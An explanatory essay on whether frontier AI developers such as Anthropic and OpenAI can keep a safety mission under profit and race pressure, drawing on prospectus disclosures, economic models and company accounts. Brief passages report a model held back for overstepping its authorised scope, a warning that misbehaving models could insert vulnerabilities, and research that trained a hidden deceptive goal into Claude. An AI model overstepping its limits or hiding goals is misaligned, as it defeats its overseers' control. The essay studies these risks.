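# Can a for-profit AI developer keep a safety mission, and can it sell repairs for the flaws its models find?

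## What the question is and whom it concerns

In October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI, the technology it sells, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The warning appeared in the company's prospectus, the document that a company must file in the United States before it first sells stock to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It concerned systems without enough safeguards, especially those that people misuse, turn into weapons or leave to act largely on their own. Risks of all kinds took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's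 shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion.

A long list of risks proves little by itself, because companies about to go public commonly publish one, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue over it later. Two of Anthropic's admissions to investors, which Mills (2026) picked out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, are more telling. The company said that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that the capabilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. On the company's own account, then, the work that brings in the money also creates the danger. Dario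 Amodei, its chief executive, called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

### Frontier developers and their missions

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Examples are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI. They sell access to their models through subscriptions to a chat assistant, metered use by other companies' software, and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and testing computer code. Models go out of date quickly, so developers must keep releasing new ones to stay at the frontier. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported from a draft of Anthropic's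 prospectus that the company told investors new models drive customer usage, and so revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Customers can cut their usage at short notice, but Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in computing costs, some of which it owes regardless of demand. A late release is therefore very expensive for a developer in that position.

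A safety mission is a stated purpose of preventing serious harm from AI, placed beside or above profit. Few companies word theirs so narrowly. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. With wording this broad, a company can release a model early because it speeds up medical research and claim to serve its mission, even if the same model helps someone build a weapon. Anthropic also told investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. An outsider can more easily check a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require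 which safeguards, because a breach is easier to recognise than a failure to benefit humanity.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In March 2019, as Neuron Makers' *The Schism* recounts, it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it did this because the computing power it needed would cost billions of dollars, more than it expected to raise in donations. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. The nonprofit kept control. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not listed on the stock market. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said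 in September 2026 that it would not list that year, and gave safety as a reason.

Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start. Seven OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, left and founded it in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman also got on badly. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that the company raised $124 million in May 2021 for AI that people could better understand and control, raised another $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees, and released Claude in March 2023. By late 2026 it employed more than 5,000 people. Like OpenAI, it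 is a public benefit corporation. It has also added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

### Two claims about profit and safety

One claim is that competition and investors gradually weaken the mission, even if everyone acts in good faith. A developer earns its revenue from new models, and its rivals release theirs every few months. It loses customers with each week of extra testing, and its shareholders expect growth. So it shortens a test or softens a commitment, always for a defensible reason, until the mission exists mostly in its documents. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up. Jacob Coxon,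 a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Some critics go further and deny that there was much of a safety mission to erode. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a newsletter post from the animal-welfare group Anima International, argues from Anthropic's corporate documents and behaviour that its real mission is to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial-data firm PitchBook, suspects that even the warnings serve the business, since a large laboratory that presents itself as the safest choice can shut out smaller rivals. If the mission was always commercial, the early record should look no better than the recent one, whereas if pressure erodes a real mission, conduct should get worse as the pressure rises.

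The opposite claim is that revenue pays for safety work and gives a company influence over the industry. Researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how they fail, and training such models costs more than charities or universities can spend. A company that sells them can pay for the research. It can also show rivals that careful development is good business. An Anthropic spokesperson described this to Nolan as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reported that Amodei made the same case on the day of the listing. Anthropic and OpenAI also expect more powerful models to help work out how to make later ones safe, according to Fortune (2026). The claim holds only if rivals copy the safe practices and the research reduces danger by more than the company's presence in the race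 increases it.

Both claims could be partly true of the same company, which might fund good research and still release its models too soon. Much depends on how much safety customers will pay for. A bank that buys an AI agent will pay for one that follows instructions and leaks no data. It has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a stolen or misused model. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Anthropic does stress safety to attract business customers, but they pay mainly for the safety that benefits them.

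### Software flaws and the sale of repairs

This problem is easiest to observe in computer security, where a developer's models can both raise the danger and supply the remedy. Suppose thousands of clinics run the same appointment software. A patient logs in and opens her record at a web address that ends in 1041. The software checks that she has logged in but not that record 1041 belongs to her, so when she changes the number to 1042, she sees a stranger's record. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use it, such as a few lines of code that step through the numbers and save every record. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case by comparing the record's owner with the person logged in.

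Someone who finds the flaw can keep it secret, sell it, publish it or report it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to release a patch (ninety days is a common limit) and only then publishes the details. If the finder published first, attackers would know how to exploit the flaw before any clinic had a defence. Once the patch is released, each clinic still has to install it, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what the maintainers fixed. A clinic that puts off the update may therefore be in more danger after the patch's release than before.

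An AI model that finds the missing check did not create the flaw, which may have been in the clinics' software for ten years, in code by programmers who had no dealings with any AI developer. The same is true of most of the flaws at issue here. AI models make these flaws easier to find, for attackers as much as for defenders. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for security work under a programme named Project Glasswing. But models can also create flaws. They now write a great deal of code, and Anthropic warned investors that misbehaving models could introduce vulnerabilities into its own systems. A customer who builds software with a developer's model could end up paying the developer to repair the model's own mistakes.

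The second question is what changes when a company earns money by repairing flaws that its own models find. A remediation business charges customers to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software. The company gets paid for removing danger, so its revenue and its mission seem to align. If one clinic pays for a patch and the maintainers adopt it, every other clinic can have it too. But demand for repairs grows as attackers get better tools, and the seller is one of the few companies able to build such tools, so it stands to gain from a danger that it helps to create. A clinic that pays for forty patches also cannot tell, even a year later, how many of those flaws an attacker would have used. This makes the service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether all of it was needed, so the seller can exaggerate the need for repairs.

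The question also concerns many people who own no shares and buy no AI. They include patients whose records are stored in the flawed software and the software's maintainers, often volunteers, who must deal with every report a model produces.

### Three grades of "compatible"

Whether a safety mission is compatible with profit depends on how much one asks of the word. A company can meet any of three standards, each harder than the one before:

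- The mission holds where it also pays. The company makes its models safer when safety brings in customers or prevents losses.
- The mission holds where it costs money. The company makes costly safety decisions, which give up revenue, time or market position for the sake of safety.
- The mission holds where it could cost the company its place at the frontier. The company stops or slows down even if its rivals do not.

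Even a company with no mission would meet the standard of doing safety work when it is profitable, so meeting that standard is little evidence of a company's motive. The standard still matters to the public, because safety work done for profit also protects people. Economic models can show the conditions under which a profit-seeking company will do this work, but not whether those conditions hold in the AI industry. A company's accounts can show that it has the money and, if it publishes the figure, how much it spends on safety. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" in its draft prospectus but gave no figure. Even a large figure would be hard to interpret, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it sell better.

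The question includes the sale of repairs because this is a case where safety work should be profitable. Counts of flaws found and patched measure the work done, but not how many attacks it prevented or what attackers found with similar tools. Experiments in other repair markets can show how sellers behave when buyers cannot check the diagnosis. Histories of earlier security firms can show what happened when companies profited from flaws they had found, but neither source covers a seller that also builds the most capable models.

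Whether a company keeps its mission when that means giving up profit depends on law and on conduct. Legal documents establish who may give up profit and who could stop them. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so they could accept some losses that outside shareholders would refuse, but no charter can show that they would. Decisions under pressure are better evidence, if one can estimate what the company gave up and guess what it would otherwise have done. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal cost Anthropic government business and may have won it customers elsewhere.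 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not stay reliably within its authorised scope. The delay set OpenAI back, though releasing a model that oversteps its instructions might have set it back further.

Evidence is scarcest on whether a safety mission changes how a developer behaves at the frontier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, the promise commits the company to falling behind if safety requires it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, got the impression from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole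 industry does. The two positions conflict once a rival refuses to slow down. Until then, a company's staying in front reveals little about its motives, because a developer that believes its influence depends on leading would try to keep leading whether it was pursuing its mission or only wanted the money.

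## Economic models of profit and safety

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, so most economic models of AI safety assume that companies want only profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who then worked at OpenAI, call this a kind of worst case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They think AI companies also have other motives, such as a wish not to hurt people, and expect these to make a company more careful and only rarely less so. If they are right, a company with a safety mission should be at least as safe as the models predict.

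### Harm to strangers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could test it for one more month, at a cost of $10 million. The extra month would cut the chance of a serious misuse incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would do $2 billion of harm. The developer would bear $200 million of that in lost customers and damages, and other people would bear the rest. On average, the extra month would prevent $20 million of harm (1% of $2 billion), twice what it costs. But it would save the developer only $2 million, so a developer that wanted only profit would skip it.

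A mission can close this gap if it is strong enough. Let w be how much the company cares about a dollar of harm to strangers relative to a dollar of its own. The testing is then worth 2 + 18w million dollars to the company, which will pay for it if w is above 8/18, or about 0.44.

The assumption that much of the harm falls on outsiders fits frontier developers well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent, where the harm falls on the people depicted. The probabilities are the weak point, because nobody can say whether a month of testing takes the risk from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. With the lower figures, the testing saves society only $2 million and isn't worth its price. Even an honest company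 has a reason to believe the lower figures if it is eager to release.

### Rewards for what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. An engineer might divide her week between adding features, which the company can count, and looking for rare failures, which is hard to measure because finding none may mean that she searched badly or that there were none to find. On a flat salary she has no financial reason to favour either task, so she may split her time as her manager asks. Once the company pays a bonus for features, each hour she spends searching reduces the bonus she can earn. If the two kinds of work tire her equally, she stops searching altogether. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who values the unmeasured task may do best to pay a flat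 salary, or to give the two tasks to different people.

Investors can create the same problem for a company's managers, because they can see revenue and user numbers every week but have no record of the catastrophes that were avoided. The theory also predicts that safety spending will shift from rare disasters towards problems that customers notice, such as wrong answers. AI developers use versions of the remedies. They set up separate safety teams, and their safety frameworks turn some of the unmeasured work into tests that a model must pass before release, though staff may then work towards passing the test. It is unclear how strong the effect is at a company whose staff joined for its mission, because such people may look for failures whether or not anyone pays them to.

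### The race to be first

Even a company that has solved its internal problems can lose business to a faster rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, which later work still draws on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

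A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, and this is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

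s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. For a lead of 0.2 the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff, whether it overtakes or stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

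A leader with the same technology can be completely safe or very likely to cause a disaster, depending on the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to each other. More teams raise the risk because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with two teams and 90% with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing the teams' capabilities also adds to the danger. If two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance drops from 80% to 70%.

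In an ordinary market, enmity comes from the money the loser misses out on, but a safety mission can add to it. A team that distrusts its rival on safety, as Anthropic's founders reportedly distrusted OpenAI, will see the rival's victory as close to a disaster, and in the model it would then take greater risks to win. A sincere mission could therefore make a company less careful, contrary to what Askell and colleagues expected.

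The model leaves out a great deal. It has a single finish line, assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and leaves out anyone outside the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team gets a payoff of zero in a disaster, so the disaster harms them all equally. The teams race even though they would suffer the disaster themselves.

### Separating the contest from the externality

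Companies might race because strangers bear the harm or because the winner takes customers from the loser. Gan (2026) tries to measure these two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, three identical labs decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe for a lab to accept the delay. He measures that risk by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole period.

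If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of r, the monthly cost of waiting, which he sets at 0.25%. A lab that chooses for itself demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and it multiplies r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term covers the contest for the commercial prize, where κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing lab demands a reduction about 33 times as large as the common rule requires.

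| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds them all | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the labs would put half their computing power into research, which largely guarantees that the contest looks important. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged across his two ways of measuring it.

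The distinction still matters for a company with a mission. If the month of testing also sends $20 million of business to a faster rival, the testing costs the company $30 million. Society loses little of that extra $20 million, because someone still serves those customers. But for 2 + 18w to exceed 30, w has to be above 1.5, which means the company would have to care more about strangers than about its own shareholders.

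More safety research does not remove the pressure to go fast. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 54%, while under a common rule the same share brings it to 4%. Part of the gain disappears in the race because the labs respond by moving faster. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it, too, could lower the risk without removing the pressure to go fast, since it sets no limit on speed. The race would slow if every lab immediately published its capability discoveries, since none could then get ahead, but a company that sells access to its models has little reason to agree.

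### Amoral drift

So far the company's owners have had fixed aims. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, show how a company whose owners care about other people can still end up behaving as if none of them did. They call this amoral drift.

Suppose a company has a million shares, worth $100 each if it operates cleanly. A dirty method would raise the value to $110 a share but do $30 million of harm to outsiders. Most shareholders would vote against it, because the harm is three times their total gain of $10 million. Then a bidder who plans to use the dirty method offers $105 a share. Someone with 100 shares can make $500 by selling, and her shares will almost certainly not decide who gets control, so she and others in her position sell. A takeover to clean up a dirty company rarely works, because the buyer would have to pay $110 for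 shares that will soon be worth $100. Altiorem's summary of Hart and Zingales's article, *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value*, notes this asymmetry. It adds that the drift toward dirty methods is weaker, but persists, if shareholders judge their actions by the consequences, and that a strict rule against taking part could prevent many such takeovers. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy, because they consider harm when voting that they can ignore when selling.

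The founders' votes at Anthropic and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI make a hostile takeover of either company unlikely at present. A slow drift away from the safety mission is more plausible. A company that needs new money every year has to sell shares to whoever will pay most for them, and those buyers tend to be the investors who expect the fastest growth.

The argument also depends on whether the harm is separable, meaning that it can be undone later at a reasonable cost. If it is, a company can make as much money as possible and let its owners pay for the repairs. The claim that AI revenue pays for safety research relies on the same reasoning. This works if the research can later remove the dangers the products created, but not if the harm is irreversible, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

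### When the market rewards safety

In most industries, companies make fairly safe products without a safety mission. Askell and colleagues attribute this to pressure from customers, liability law and regulation. Customers exert this pressure only if they can tell how safe a product is and prefer the safer one. The company must also expect to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter.

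In the example, suppose that the month of testing also makes the model more reliable, which brings in $9 million of extra business. The developer now gains $11 million for an outlay of $10 million, so it would run the tests for the money alone. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this case in detail. One provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents like this cost the agencies money, so each wants fewer of them than its competitors, and this competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The opposite happens in a race, because racing companies give up speed to be safe, whereas the agencies get a cheaper and better service.

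The provider in Tsoy's model may still spend too little on safety training, because it pays for the training before it bargains over its fees, and its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy also assumes that safety training does not make the AI model less useful, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His result therefore covers the safety that a buyer notices. How much safety buyers demand depends on what a developer sells and to whom. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, makes the same point about the different ways AI companies try to become profitable.

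Liability law can make a company pay for harm to strangers as well. The month of testing is worth its $10 million cost once the developer has to pay half of the $2 billion. But a court can only take what a company has. If the developer owned only $500 million, the testing would be worth at most $5 million to it, however strict the law. Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, could pay for a $2 billion incident, but not for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

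Making a company pay for all the harm is not always ideal either. The example left out the model's users, who lose something while they wait for it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) include them in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find that a company without competitors releases its AI at the right time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit's share of the combined benefit to itself and its users. If users gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a third of the harm. If it paid for all of it, it would wait too long, since it receives only a third of the benefit.

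A competitor upsets this balance. Choi and colleagues model two companies, where the first to release gains an advantage. They find that both may release too early even when the law has set liability correctly, sometimes only because each expects the other to. Competition can also delay release. If a rival's release is the best way to find out whether the technology is safe, each company may wait for the other to take the risk. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for an AI model that thieves have already copied.

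Insurance could help a company that is liable for more than it can pay. An insurer that covered the full $2 billion would have to charge about $40 million for the untested model and $20 million for the tested one. Testing would therefore save the developer about $20 million in premiums, twice what the tests cost. But the insurer has to know how likely each model is to cause the loss, and it has no record of past losses for new kinds of AI. Askell and colleagues add that some harms may be too large for any insurer to cover.

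If a regulator requires everyone to test, the delay no longer sends customers to a rival and the cost falls back to $10 million. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers have together made failures expensive in their industry. These pressures are much weaker in AI. Regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and a company may be able to move to another country. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise spending on safety, but that very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

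Where these pressures are too weak and being first is valuable, Askell and colleagues argue that companies have to cooperate. Cooperation is more likely if they trust each other, if they would all gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot by failing to, and if no company would lose much by being careful alone or gain much by cheating. Frontier developers would clearly all lose a lot if cooperation failed, but the other conditions are harder to meet, especially trust.

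### Companies that fear the disaster themselves

Some heads of AI companies say that the technology could kill everyone, including them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this shared danger may not make them more careful, however terrible the disaster, because a company that stays out of the race is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Suppose that the rivals will go ahead anyway, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is still 30% when the company joins them, the risk gives it no reason to stay out. But if joining raises the chance to 31%, the extra percentage point matters more the worse the catastrophe would be, and a large enough catastrophe should keep the company out. The conclusion therefore depends on the company's belief that it adds nothing to the danger, and a company that wants to join has a motive to believe this.

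Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that the firms would suffer the catastrophe in any case, so they may as well take part "and hope to be the one that wins". On this account, an executive can sincerely warn of disaster, ask for regulation and still build the technology as fast as possible.

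The same model is relevant to the claim that revenue pays for safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. Whether it also makes that AI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, richer firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk.

Fear of disaster can stop a race between AI companies if they can see what each other is doing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that can stop developing at any time and keep profiting from the technology they already have. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by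 3% and carries a 2% chance of a disaster that ends both firms, the firm continues. When that chance reaches 4%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each firm sees at once what the other does, both stop by that point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone.

This breaks down if news that a firm has stopped travels slowly. The firm might fall far behind before its rival reacted, so both may keep going until the disaster comes. The same happens whenever each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer when they know less about each other's capability. The two results are compatible, and together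 they suggest that companies should let outsiders verify that they have slowed down without revealing how far ahead they are.

### If the careful company leaves

People who work at safety-minded developers often argue that if they left the race, only careless companies would remain. Gan's scenario is a partial test of this argument. In it, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three racing labs and 53% with two. If one of the three stays but almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. In this scenario, a lab lowers the risk slightly more by leaving than by staying and holding back, and both options are much safer than continuing to race at full speed.

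But the case for staying depends on some companies being more careful than others, and in both Gan's model and *Racing to the Precipice*, all developers are equally careful. Suppose the developer in the earlier example runs its month of tests and its rival does not. If the developer leaves and the rival takes over its customers, the chance of an incident goes back up from 1% to 2%. The public is better off if the careful company stays, unless its presence makes the rival hurry more. The argument would also justify staying for a company that is only slightly more careful than whoever would replace it.

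The models differ on whether one company's caution makes its rivals more cautious. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that a small step back by one lab has this effect only if the prize for winning is large compared with what the labs would earn anyway. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. An announcement alone is unlikely to be a convincing commitment, because the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive.

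### How much a head start is worth

All the pessimistic results depend on a large advantage for whoever comes first. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to timing, the racing labs' chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improves the next model, a better model helps its developer's own programmers build the next one faster, and customers who have taught an AI agent their habits are reluctant to switch. Askell and colleagues are less sure. They point out that later entrants did better in many industries, because they could learn from the leader's research and knew more about the market and the rules. They also think AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which a company far ahead of the others has less reason to cut corners on safety.

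If customers can cut their usage at short notice, as Anthropic warns investors, a company that releases a model late will lose some of them quickly. But it can win them back quickly once its model is ready, and the faster rival's gain may last only a few months. In that case, a delay for safety costs less than it would in a race with a single winner, and even a company with a fairly weak safety mission could accept it.

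## Company accounts: does revenue pay for safety work?

In an economic model, a company simply chooses how much to spend on safety. Anthropic's accounts, public since it filed for its listing, show how much it has to spend and how much it already owes. They also allow a test of the claim that selling AI pays for making it safe, which rests on four premises:

- Safety researchers need access to frontier models.
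- Frontier models cost more than charities or governments will pay.
- The company spends a meaningful part of its revenue on safety.
- Its research reduces the danger by more than its presence in the race adds.

A company could be right about access and cost and still do harm, if it spent little on safety or made its rivals hurry.

### Access to frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case most fully, giving four reasons for working on large models. First, the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Second, some safety methods don't work on small models. One example is debate, in which AI models argue against each other so that a person can judge them more easily. Third, researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because they want to use it on future models. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very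 dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

These are reasons to have access to a frontier model, which doesn't require leading the field. In 2023, Anthropic worried that careful researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier", but a lab a few months behind would have avoided that. Anthropic acted accordingly at first. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

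By October 2026 Amodei was giving another reason. In a reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the "race to the top" is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. This argument is about influence over rivals, and it requires more of the company than the argument about research did, because a company that only needs models to study can let others go first.

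Some safety research doesn't need a frontier model. In 2023 Anthropic planned to deliberately train dangerous tendencies, such as deception, into small models, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a similar project from that year, in which researchers built a version of Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception.

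Outsiders can study frontier models too. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But Anthropic invited METR, and it removed a good deal from METR's report before publication. The premise about access is therefore partly right. Researchers do need frontier models for some of their work, and they are most likely to get them at a company that wants the research done, though that company doesn't need to be ahead of everyone else.

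### What a frontier developer costs

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that training the leading AI systems still cost far less than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which governments funded. A government that wanted a frontier model for safety research could have afforded one at the time, so cost was less of an obstacle than unwillingness.

Anthropic's computing costs have since grown. It spent $7.3 billion on computing power in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, computing and infrastructure cost it $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the amended prospectus. Public and charitable budgets for AI safety are much smaller. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce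 that became its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the American institute had about $10 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. These budgets may have grown since, but they are very unlikely to have grown a hundredfold.

The comparison exaggerates what a pure research laboratory would need, since much of Anthropic's computing power serves customers. But a laboratory that relied on grants would still fall further behind every year. The research group Epoch AI notes that revenue and investment have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole has.

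### Whose money it is

For most of Anthropic's history, investors paid for the research. Its revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, well below its computing bill. That changed in 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives the figures for the two latest quarters from the amended prospectus of 2 November:

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
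|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.29 billion |

The operating result is what remains of revenue after the cost of running the business, including research. The net loss is much larger because Anthropic raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender pays $100 for a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $30, the note is worth $300. The company must then record that it owes $200 more, which counts as a loss even though it has paid nothing. Existing shareholders bear the real cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company after the lender converts.

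Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was a charge of this kind, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The charge grew because investors thought the company was worth more, so it is not evidence of whether Anthropic can afford safety research.

Two large expenses contributed to the small operating loss in the third quarter. Customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, so it bought $5 billion more at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations, again without paying cash (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*, 2026). Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4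 billion for the quarter.

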